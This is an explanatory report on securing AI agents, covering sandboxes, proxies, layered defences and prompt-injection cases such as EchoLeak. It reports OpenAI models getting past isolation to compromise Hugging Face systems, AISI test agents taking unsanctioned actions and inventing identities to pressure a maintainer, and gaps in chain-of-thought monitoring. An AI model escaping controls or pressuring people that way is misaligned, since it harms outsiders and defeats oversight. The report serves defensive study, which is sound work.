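Every script that runs in a sandbox can read any credential stored there, so file limits can't protect a credential that a script needs. The cloud version of Claude Code therefore keeps its GitHub credentials outside the sandbox.

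When Claude uploads changes, Git contacts a proxy outside the sandbox, using a limited credential that Anthropic made for this purpose. The proxy, in effect a policy gateway for one service, checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the changes are going to the branch (a separate line of changes) that the user configured. It attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request only if these checks pass. A hijacked script could still upload bad code to the permitted branch, but it couldn't take the GitHub token and use it elsewhere.

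### Claude Code's sandbox and its 84% figure

When Anthropic introduced the sandbox for Claude Code, the tool by default asked before it changed a file or ran most commands. With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run commands without asking if they stay within limits set in advance. Commands can read and change files in the current project folder but can't modify files outside it. Network traffic goes through a proxy that checks each domain, and the user can approve new domains. The limits also apply to any programs a command starts.

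On Linux, bubblewrap enforces the file limits and a relay called socat carries traffic to the proxy, according to Anthropic's set-up instructions. Users can add or remove permitted folders and domains, and a company can replace the proxy with one that applies its own rules to outgoing traffic.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% among its own staff. Since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, replacing routine prompts with a fixed limit probably loses little protection. But the 84% figure measures interruptions, not attacks, and a sandbox that allowed too much would also reduce prompts.

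The announcement overstates the protection when it says that sandboxing leaves a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Anthropic's guide to choosing an isolation method warns that a sandbox with any outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still alter the project's code. Isolation also doesn't change what is sent to the model. If Claude reads a confidential contract, the text goes to Anthropic or another model provider with or without a sandbox.

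### The Codex sandbox for Windows

Sandboxing Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was harder on Windows, which had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen, May 2026) describes how OpenAI built the sandbox. In September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restriction.

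The team wanted Codex to read files almost anywhere, write only in the user's workspace, and have no internet access unless the user asked for it. It considered three Windows features:

| Windows feature | Attraction | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| AppContainer | Strong limits enforced by Windows | Suits apps with needs known in advance, not an agent that may run any developer tool |
| Windows Sandbox | A disposable virtual machine | Separate from the user's files and tools, and unavailable on Windows Home |
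| Integrity levels | Blocks less trusted programs from changing more trusted files | Would open the workspace to every low-trust program, not just Codex |

The first working version used write-restricted tokens. Windows attaches a token to each running program to record its identity and privileges; these tokens are different from OAuth tokens. Codex created an artificial identity called "sandbox-write" and gave it permission to write in the workspace. A command could change a file only if the real user had permission and so did at least one identity on a restricted list, such as "sandbox-write".

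Codex also stopped sandboxed code from writing to certain folders inside the workspace, including the one where Git keeps its settings. Git can run scripts from that folder, so a script planted there might otherwise run later with the user's full rights.

These file limits worked without an administrator's permission, but the network limits were weak. Codex changed settings that programs usually check, so that web traffic went to a dead address, and it put fake versions of some connection tools where programs would find them before the real ones. This stopped many ordinary programs from connecting. Wiesen calls the network limits only "advisory", because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. Even harmless programs might do so if they had their own networking code.

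A firewall could block such connections, but Windows couldn't apply a firewall rule to the artificial identity. A rule against Python would have blocked the user's own Python programs as well as the agent's. The team's solution was to create two extra Windows users, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline user. A command now starts like this:

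1. Codex, running as the real user, starts a small helper program as one of the sandbox users.
2. The helper creates a write-restricted token for that user.
3. It starts the command with that token, and any programs that the command starts have the same limits.

This design needs an administrator's approval during installation. Because one Windows user normally can't read another's personal folders, the installer also has to grant the sandbox users read access to many folders. This can take so long that the installer does some of it in the background.

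The redesign replaced a network limit that programs could ignore with one that Windows enforces. Wiesen reports no test against an attacker, so the account is better evidence of how the design works than of how well it resists attack. The broad read access also becomes a risk once a user turns the network on, because the firewall rules don't apply to the sandbox's online user. A command that the agent was tricked into running could then read a private file and send it out unless something else stopped it.

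### Leaks through a permitted site

An allow-list limits which sites a script can reach, but not whose account it uses there. If the company lets the assistant's sandbox connect to GitHub to download software, a fraudster could trick the assistant into running a script that uploads the payroll file to the fraudster's GitHub account. A proxy that checks only the site's name would allow the upload.

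Common allow-lists include many sites where this could happen. The cloud version's default list includes GitHub, two similar sites and several container registries, according to Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's documentation. Users can turn off network access or allow every site.

The Git proxy tightens such a list by checking where within GitHub an upload is going. Each service needs its own checks, though, and a web form or comment box may be another way to send data. It is often easier to keep payroll data out of the sandbox, since the comparison script doesn't need it and can't upload files it has no access to.

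### Services on both sides of the boundary

A sandbox can also leak data through a shared service that can reach the outside. Suppose the script sends invoices to the company's document converter, which has internet access to load linked images. A malicious invoice might make the converter act as a confused deputy and contact an outside address, even though the sandbox blocks the script's own connections.

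Services on the same computer create similar risks. Programs on Linux often communicate through Unix sockets, which are local channels that don't use the network. Some of these sockets connect to powerful services. For example, the program that manages containers may be able to start a new container with access to all the host's files. In the Linux version of Claude Code's sandbox, the filter that blocks Unix sockets is optional.

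A company should therefore treat every service the sandbox can reach as part of the boundary. For the converter, that means removing its internet access or giving it an allow-list too. The same applies to shared storage, because a script in one sandbox could leave instructions in a file that an agent in another sandbox later reads.

### A sandbox that isn't running

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default on a user's own computer, so the protection described in the announcement applies only after someone turns it on with the /sandbox command. Codex runs every command in its sandbox unless the user chooses full access.

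A sandbox can also fail to start, for example if a required program is missing. By default, Claude Code then warns the user and runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can change a setting, listed in Claude Almanac, to make Claude Code refuse to run instead. This inconveniences a programmer with a broken installation, but a company that relies on the sandbox to protect payroll data needs it.

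Exceptions can weaken a working sandbox. Users can let a command exceed the sandbox's limits, and they may approve a new domain without considering what a script could send there.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

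In August, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes for jobs that run code written by models. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post from the training site iximiuz Labs, argues more generally that containers don't isolate code securely, because kernels have vulnerabilities.

OpenAI also built network controls intended to keep working even if one job or supporting service is compromised. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in place when nobody needs them.

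In October, OpenAI went further and moved the training and evaluation of its most advanced models offline. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. Without live internet access, data can't leak through permitted sites, but engineers have to supply local copies of any software or web pages that a task needs.

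OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack these boundaries. The tests covered escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should be separate. Such tests can keep up with improving models better than a fixed list of checks, but they can't rule out other routes.

Other changes are meant to catch a model that gets past its isolation. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's written reasoning, whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff must pause the activity if they can't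 establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output stops too. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to intervene, so an agent could continue for half an hour while staff investigate an alert. This response may be fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but a script can upload a payroll file in seconds. Network limits have to prevent that kind of loss, because stopping the script afterwards doesn't undo the upload.

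OpenAI has also proposed making it harder to start or continue a risky run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The company's goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but it regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

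OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides its safeguards among research, staff use and public release, with the strictest sandboxes at the research stage. A company that builds its accounts assistant on a released OpenAI model still has to isolate the assistant's scripts on its own servers.

### Unsanctioned actions with the sandbox intact

Outside organisations that test models need isolation too, and OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees with them on scope, internet access and the handling of credentials. At one such organisation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened without any agent trying to break out of the virtual machines that separated the agents from the Institute's other systems.

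The Institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the model developers' filters against hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. The agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project also invented several identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer rejected it, and the Institute found no evidence of harm outside the test.

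Bhushan calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The open internet connection gave the agents access to GitHub, where they could both download tools and write to strangers.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a rate for ordinary use, because the task was very hard and mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. The faulty prompts don't explain every case, since some agents took unpermitted actions even with correct instructions. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

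The activity began on 25 July. No system monitored the agents' actions in real time, and nobody noticed the activity until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged traffic to Tor, a network that hides where connections come from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

AISI plans to add monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also building finer network controls for this kind of test, like those it already used in its other evaluations. Staff will have to justify each grant of internet access. The accounts assistant could need much less access than AISI's agents had. If its comparison script needs a library from GitHub, an administrator can install the library beforehand and give the sandbox no connection to GitHub.

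## What each layer adds when they are combined

The accounts assistant could have every protection described so far: a trained model, a filter on incoming email, a policy gateway, a signed identity, a limited token and a sandbox. This is defence in depth, and it helps only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three, so about one of 1,000 fraudulent invoices would succeed. If the layers share a weakness, attacks that get past one may also get past the others, and as many as 100 of the 1,000 invoices could succeed.

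Most combinations fall somewhere between these extremes. For two layers with failure rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both fail on the same input as:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

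Defences that look separate can share a weakness. The gateway and the finance manager's approval screen both rely on the supplier's record, so a fraudster who gets the accounts clerk to change that record defeats both.

### How often layers fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 dangerous agent actions that a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

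The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the measured 1.3%. Under the same assumption, two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%, nearly five times as many.

Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers, n = ln(P) / ln(g), where P is the share that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent layer would. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers on a strict count, and the rules plus one judge to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made no clear difference.

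A layer can fail independently of the others and still be weak. The rules missed 52.9% of actions in areas they weren't written for, such as cloud accounts and databases. A layer's own score is also a poor guide to what it will add to the other layers. Adding a set of cloud rules reduced the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict count, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

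The measured miss rate also depends on how a test counts actions referred to a person. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The experiment had no human reviewer, so it couldn't establish which rate was right.

These results come from fixed examples, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that gets past both them and a judge. Yang detected no correlation between the failures of the two kinds of layer in the main data, but this does not prove that the layers are independent. Their failures overlapped much more on a set of risky code from another research team.

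Alotaibi and Ahmed did test safeguards for chat models against adaptive attacks. Estimates based on testing each layer alone were too low in every comparison precise enough to judge. They also underestimated wrongful refusals, predicting that 60% of harmless prompts would be refused when the measured rate was 83%. A company can't reliably predict how its complete system will behave by testing the parts separately.

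### One rule with four conditions

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, put several layers on one request path and measured each one's contribution. The agent only proposes actions. Software outside it runs an action only if four conditions hold:

execute ⇔ identity ∧ policy ∧ attestation ∧ (R ≤ τ)

The identity layer requires a valid signature on a credential that names the request and the caller's role and tenant (one of the customer organisations sharing the system). The attestation layer requires evidence that the program about to carry out the action is running approved code.

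Policy consists of four rules. The caller's role must permit the tool, only administrators may use restricted data, the data must belong to the caller's own tenant, and a delegated request must have a trust score of at least 0.65 out of 1.

R is a risk score from 0 to 100, and τ is the highest score allowed, normally 75:

R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 20 × (1 − trust)

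The first three scores also run from 0 to 100. Prompt risk is meant to come from a classifier that looks for injected instructions, user risk from signs of unusual behaviour, and compliance risk from the sensitivity of the data. An administrator chooses the weights, which are not probabilities.

Suppose the classifier rates the invoice as almost certainly hostile, with a prompt risk of 95. With a user risk of 10, a compliance risk of 50 and a trust score of 0.9, R is 33.25 + 2.5 + 10 + 2, or 47.75. That is well below 75, so the payment would go ahead. None of the four policy rules would stop it either, because they don't compare the payee with the supplier's record.

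### The 2,000 requests

Ali and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic requests, each a structured record with fields such as role, tool, tenant and risk scores. Of these, 1,093 were attacks from eight families. The other 907 were harmless in intent, but 352 of them were for something the caller wasn't entitled to, so the system should allow only 555. The false-denial rate is the share of these 555 that it blocks.

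The researchers ran the same requests through six configurations. They then repeated the experiment on nine more sets of requests from the same generator.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Prevention | Mean of ten sets | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, with the restricted-data rule | 737 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Roles and tenant binding | 790 | 72.3% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Full policy and risk score | 815 | 74.6% | 76.7% | 4.7% |
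| Policy and credential checks | 823 | 75.3% | 77.5% | 4.7% |
| Policy and attestation checks | 823 | 75.3% | 77.5% | 4.7% |
| All of these, with signed records of decisions | 823 | 75.3% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The full policy blocked 78 more attacks than roles alone, but 53 of those were due to tenant binding, which an ordinary access-control list can enforce. Over the ten sets, policy added an average of 6.2 percentage points to roles alone, but only 2.3 to roles with tenant binding. Those 2.3 points came with false denials, which averaged 4.3%. In the first set, 20 of the 26 false denials were delegated requests whose trust scores were too low, and the other six exceeded the risk limit.

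The averages conceal large differences between the families:

| Attack family | Requests | Blocked by roles | Blocked by all layers | Still successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 206 | 105 | 110 | 46.6% |
| Tool abuse | 192 | 150 | 152 | 20.8% |
| Privilege escalation | 151 | 151 | 151 | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | 145 | 52 | 61 | 57.9% |
| Data exfiltration | 130 | 117 | 117 | 10.0% |
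| Credential compromise | 101 | 92 | 101 | 0% |
| Cross-tenant access | 91 | 38 | 91 | 0% |
| Policy conflict | 77 | 32 | 40 | 48.1% |

The zeros for privilege escalation and cross-tenant access show little more than that the relevant rules were enabled. Every privilege-escalation request asked for a tool outside the caller's role, so any system that checked roles would have blocked them all.

### Why the cryptographic gain is small

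Credential checks blocked eight attacks that policy had allowed. Each request had a role, tool and tenant that were permitted and a sufficient trust score, so no rule about those attributes could have distinguished it from a legitimate request. Six had credentials signed with an attacker's key, and two had genuine credentials copied from other requests. Checking the signature exposed both kinds.

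The gain is small partly because the signature check came after the policy layer. All 101 requests in the credential family had bad credentials, so a signature check applied first would have rejected every one. The policy layer had already blocked 93 of them for other reasons, such as asking for a privileged tool, leaving eight for the signature check to catch. The gain also depends on the mix of attacks, since a test with more forged credentials would have made cryptography look more valuable.

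Attestation blocked the same eight requests because the generator had also given a tampered program to every request with a bad credential. When the two faults were then assigned separately, 92 compromised requests got past the policy over ten sets. Credential checks caught 61 of them and attestation caught 58. Together they caught all 92, because the two layers now failed for different reasons.

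Neither result covers a stolen signing key. The prototype is also open to replay attacks, because its credentials don't expire and it keeps no list of used ones.

### Why memory poisoning still succeeds

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information that an agent stores and uses later. For example, the accounts assistant might store a note that the printing firm has changed banks, then act on it the following week. Policy reduced the success rate of these attacks only from 64.1% to 57.9%, and the other layers didn't reduce it further.

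Every successful memory-poisoning request was for a permitted tool, at a permitted sensitivity level, in the caller's own tenant. The only sign of an attack was a high score for prompt or compliance risk. Even if both scores were 100, they would add only 55 points to R. The other 20 points needed to reach 75 would have to come from low trust or user risk, which the generator had set at random. Only 2.7% of all attacks scored above 75.

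The 57.9% therefore results from how the researchers built the requests and weighted the formula, and doesn't estimate how often memory poisoning works against real agents. But the underlying problem is real, because a payment to the wrong supplier can have the same role, tool and tenant as a payment to the right one. Systems such as CaMeL and Fides track where a value came from, which is information these checks don't have.

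### Choosing a risk limit

Lowering τ stops more attacks but also denies more legitimate requests:

| Risk limit τ | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

Lowering the limit from 75 to 60 blocks 92 more attacks and denies 77 more legitimate requests. Ali and colleagues conclude that a company should choose the lower limit if a successful attack harms it more than about 0.84 times as much as a wrongly denied request.

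That ratio of false denials to attacks stopped applies only to a set with about two attacks for every legitimate request. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the same change would cause roughly 1,600 false denials for each extra attack it stopped. This could still be worthwhile for £4,200 payments if a clerk can clear a denial in a few seconds, but not for every email the assistant opens. Ali and colleagues suggest stricter limits for tools that change something than for tools that only read, which would put most of the false denials where an attack does most damage.

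The trade-off also affects filters that read incoming text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, one of the detectors that adaptive attackers had already beaten, with the recent model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from less than 10% to zero, but it also cut task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks generated against the filtered agent succeeded 8.2% of the time. With this filter, the company would have lost more than a third of the agent's useful work and still been open to fraud.

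Ali's checks add much less delay. With every layer on, the median decision took 0.097 milliseconds, and 99% of decisions took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Most of that time was spent creating and checking signatures. The measurements leave out the network and the model, which would normally take far longer.

### Replaying AgentDojo

Ali and colleagues also built a gateway for AgentDojo and set its two rules before the test. Destination binding requires any recipient, bank account, web address or similar destination to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. Intent binding requires the request to contain a matching word for risky actions, such as deleting a file or changing a password.

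The researchers took the directory from each simulated workplace before adding any attacks. If the list of suppliers were also untouched by attackers, destination binding would stop the accounts assistant from paying the account ending in 7720.

The test replayed, without running a model, the tool calls that AgentDojo lists as the correct way to complete each user task and each attack. Of the 949 pairings of a user task with an attack, 588 had an attacker's goal that required a call with side effects, and the gateway blocked 523 of these (88.9%). It allowed every listed call for 91 of the 97 user tasks. Most of the other 361 pairings had no listed calls to replay.

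| Suite | Attacker goals blocked | User tasks unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 238 of 240 | 40 of 40 |
| Travel | 79 of 120 | 20 of 20 |
| Banking | 143 of 144 | 15 of 16 |
| Slack | 63 of 84 | 16 of 21 |

None of the successful attacks involved a suspicious destination. Attackers got the agent to send a phishing link to a genuine colleague in Slack, and to create a calendar event or recommend a hotel in the travel suite. Five of the six blocked user tasks involved inviting someone whose email address was on a web page but not in the directory. The gateway can't distinguish such an address from one an attacker planted.

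### What the design leaves untested

A replay shows which calls the gateway would stop if an agent obeyed the attacker completely, but not how often a live model would obey or what it would do after a denial. A goal counted as blocked if the gateway denied any one of the listed calls, but a live agent might reach the goal through a different sequence. It might also give up on a legitimate task after one denial, so the count of 91 unaffected tasks isn't a completion rate.

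The sandbox was also simulated. The prototype converted each request into a standard form and computed a digest, but created no boundary around the program's memory or files. The experiment therefore measured the attestation check and provides no evidence about how well a sandbox would limit damage.

The researchers also designed the synthetic attacks, the basic access controls and the policy. They gave each attack family the attributes that its intended defence checks, so the ten sets of requests show only that the results are stable for one generator. The AgentDojo test is better evidence of whether the results would hold for real attackers, because other people wrote its attacks.

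### Similar checks with a live model

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) came closer to a live test. It ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo tasks and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. This simulates a model that the attacker has taken over, while the rest of the agent runs normally.

Muruaga's system checks six conditions, covering identity, scope, the current task, approval, record-keeping and the user's stated purpose. The scope check also prohibits some combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. Across 609 pairings, theft of data or money fell to zero from 75–100%, depending on the suite. Destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

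Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 12 created calendar events, one of the actions that also got past Ali's gateway. In each case, the user's task allowed that type of action. Four others deleted files because the list of prohibited combinations did not include reading followed by deletion. How well each layer works depends on the list written for it. In a separate test without a live model, removing one prohibited combination from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

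With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these checks reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions held for review, and by 13.9 points when the system denied them all. Such losses don't appear in Ali's replay. Progent also stopped every attack in a matched comparison and completed about as many tasks, so the longer list of conditions had no measurable advantage in that test.

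### When layers break one another

An attack success rate of zero may only mean that the agent has stopped working. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) and *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) each compared combinations of defences using live models. The first four rows below show Yin's results for DeepSeek-chat under fixed attacks in a small test environment that Yin built. The other rows show the *DefenseComposer* results for Gemini 2.5 Flash under fixed AgentDojo attacks.

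| Defences | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (Yin) | 33.3% | 100% |
| Limits on tool arguments alone | 6.7% | 100% |
| Confirmation gate and limits on tool arguments | 0% | 100% |
| Protective prompt and keyword filter | 0% | 0% |
| None (Chen and colleagues) | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Delimiters and tool filtering | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| Spotlighting, two text cleaners and an action checker | 0% | 5.0% |

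Both of Yin's combinations stopped every attack, but the one based on a prompt and keywords also stopped all 20 legitimate tasks. The protective prompt alone caused this, because the model stopped producing calls the program could run. The confirmation gate reads a record that the platform keeps and the model can't edit. On AgentDojo's full banking suite, the better combination reduced attack success from 4.3% to 0.5%, but also reduced task completion by 6.9 points.

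With four layers in place, 38 of 40 legitimate tasks failed. Chen and colleagues examined these failures and found that the layers had interfered with one another in 30 of them. Markers around untrusted text could corrupt a file's identifier, and a cleaner could remove the evidence an action checker needed to approve a call. If the accounts assistant had such a cleaner, the cleaner might delete "please pay by Friday" from a genuine invoice because the phrase looks like a command. The checker might then have no grounds to approve the payment.

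During the fixed attacks, the four-layer agent made no calls that could change anything, not even legitimate ones. Attacks designed for each combination succeeded 8.0% of the time against both the four-layer and two-layer agents. The extra layers removed nearly all the agent's usefulness without making it any safer against an attacker who knew about them.

Chen and colleagues then changed how the layers pass information to one another. This raised task completion with four layers from 5% to 35%, still less than half the unprotected rate, and kept attack success on the fixed tests at zero. The two-layer combination used 40% fewer tokens than running with no defence, because the model had fewer tools available.

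### Adding and removing layers

Several studies add layers in sequence and report how far the attack success rate falls. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), the rate fell from 73.2% to 41.0% with content filtering, to 23.4% with a prompt that separates levels of authority, and to 8.7% with the complete system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined signed messages, text cleaning, restricted privileges and anomaly detection for teams of agents, and reduced the rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. These measures added 225 milliseconds to a six-agent task, including 180 milliseconds for text cleaning.

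Combining layers doesn't always help this much. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested Anthropic's computer-use agent on instructions hidden in on-screen content. The agent's model was trained to resist injections, and the surrounding software had a further defence. Attack success stayed below 60% on every platform, whereas for agents without these two defences it often reached 100% on some platforms. Adding a protective prompt did not reliably help. The models are old, but the result is consistent with a weakness that training and the prompt share, since both rely on the model to recognise a hostile instruction.

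Removing a layer is the usual way to measure its contribution, but the result depends on how the system then treats the cases that layer used to handle. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a gateway that sends borderline inputs to a classifier. They switched off the classifier and tested the gateway on 25,000 prompts. 674 decisions changed when the gateway treated the borderline inputs as allowed, 135 when it left them unresolved (which normally means blocking them), and 12 when it treated them as malicious.

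They then kept the classifier in place but fixed its answer, first as "malicious" and then as "harmless". Only 152 decisions differed between the two runs, and all 152 inputs were attacks. Even a perfect classifier couldn't do better than always answering "malicious", because other rules prevented it from releasing any harmless input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences. Evaluations of 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating parts, and none of the 19 was tested with a fixed answer. Ali's experiment avoids this ambiguity because each check is one condition in a single rule, and leaving a check out means treating it as passed.

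A backup layer may also appear to contribute nothing while the main one works. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to extract secrets from a chat system. A fixed filter on the output prevented every leak, alone or combined with other defences. When they removed it from the full set of defences, 0.5% of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a complete secret. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

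A limit on the accounts assistant's payees might likewise make no difference in a test where the gateway already blocks every fraudulent payment. The company can turn off the gateway's payee check in a test environment and send the same invoices again to see which fraudulent payments the limit blocks.

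## Building security in compared with patching later

The company could leave out most of these layers at first, connect the accounts assistant to the mailbox and the bank, and fix problems only after a fraud or a researcher's warning. This would get a useful product to staff sooner. Under security by design, the company would instead restrict payees, credentials and network access before the first invoice arrived.

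### The argument in five premises

The case for building security in runs roughly as follows:

1. A model reads instructions and data in one channel, so hostile text always has some chance of steering it.
2. A patch removes known attacks but leaves that weakness in place.
3. Attackers change their methods to get around a patch.
4. Limits outside the model hold whatever the model is told.
5. Such limits are costly to add once interfaces, credentials and habits have settled.

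If all five are true, a company should set the outside limits before it deploys an agent.

The premise about the single channel is the best supported. Microsoft (2025) describes indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of modern language models, which agrees with David C's account for the National Cyber Security Centre. The word "always" is the weak part, because nobody has shown that training can't reduce the chance of a successful attack to a level a business would accept, and some recent models have resisted every attack in particular tests.

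Some patches stop only known attacks, while others also stop new ones. Retraining a detector on last month's malicious emails may do little against next month's. But if a company stops its assistant from loading any outside image, attackers can't use image loading to steal data, even with new emails.

Attackers can adapt to defences, as Nasr and colleagues demonstrated on twelve of them. Microsoft ran a public contest to test its defences, and more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 attack prompts. There is less evidence that criminals adapt, because those that security companies have caught often used plain instructions that an ordinary detector might recognise.

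For limits enforced outside the model, Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The guarantee covers only what the limit covers, so a rule restricting whom an agent can pay does not stop it from leaking a contract.

The claim about late additions is the hardest to test. The best evidence would come from building the same agent twice, once with limits from the start and once without, and comparing the costs and losses. EchoLeak and the history of MCP are real, large-scale cases, but neither includes such a comparison.

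### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public information. The security company Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it later became CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

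The attack began with an outsider's email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal files. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacted that address automatically while displaying the answer, so the employee didn't have to click anything.

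Microsoft already had three defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the ones in this attack read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft service that could contact other sites on request.

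EchoLeak got past both the link filter and the browser rule, which were limits outside the model. This counts against the simplest version of the fourth premise. Outside limits must cover every route, including services that can act as confused deputies, to hold regardless of what the model is told.

### What the fix changed and what it left

Microsoft had started repairs by April and completed the fix in May, before Aim published its findings. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them.

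According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Microsoft may have changed more than it made public.

Removing links and images closes routes for stolen data, but the model still reads strangers' text alongside confidential files. The options address that problem and come close to the principle Aim's researchers proposed, that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data. But they protect only the companies that use them, and they make Copilot ignore messages that might contain the answer an employee needs. The accounts assistant couldn't use such an option, because its job is to compare outsiders' invoices with internal records.

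Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot's design would have stopped EchoLeak if Copilot had never used unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. They ran no experiments, and in their table of defences they mark this kind of separation as failing to stop the automatic leak, but a strict list of permitted sites as stopping it. Microsoft could add such a list to a finished product, so the case supports limits outside the model more clearly than it supports building them in from the start.

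### Copilot before and after EchoLeak

A similar leak had affected Copilot a year earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a malicious email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Researchers discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025) describes the 2025 attack as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. It attributes them to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

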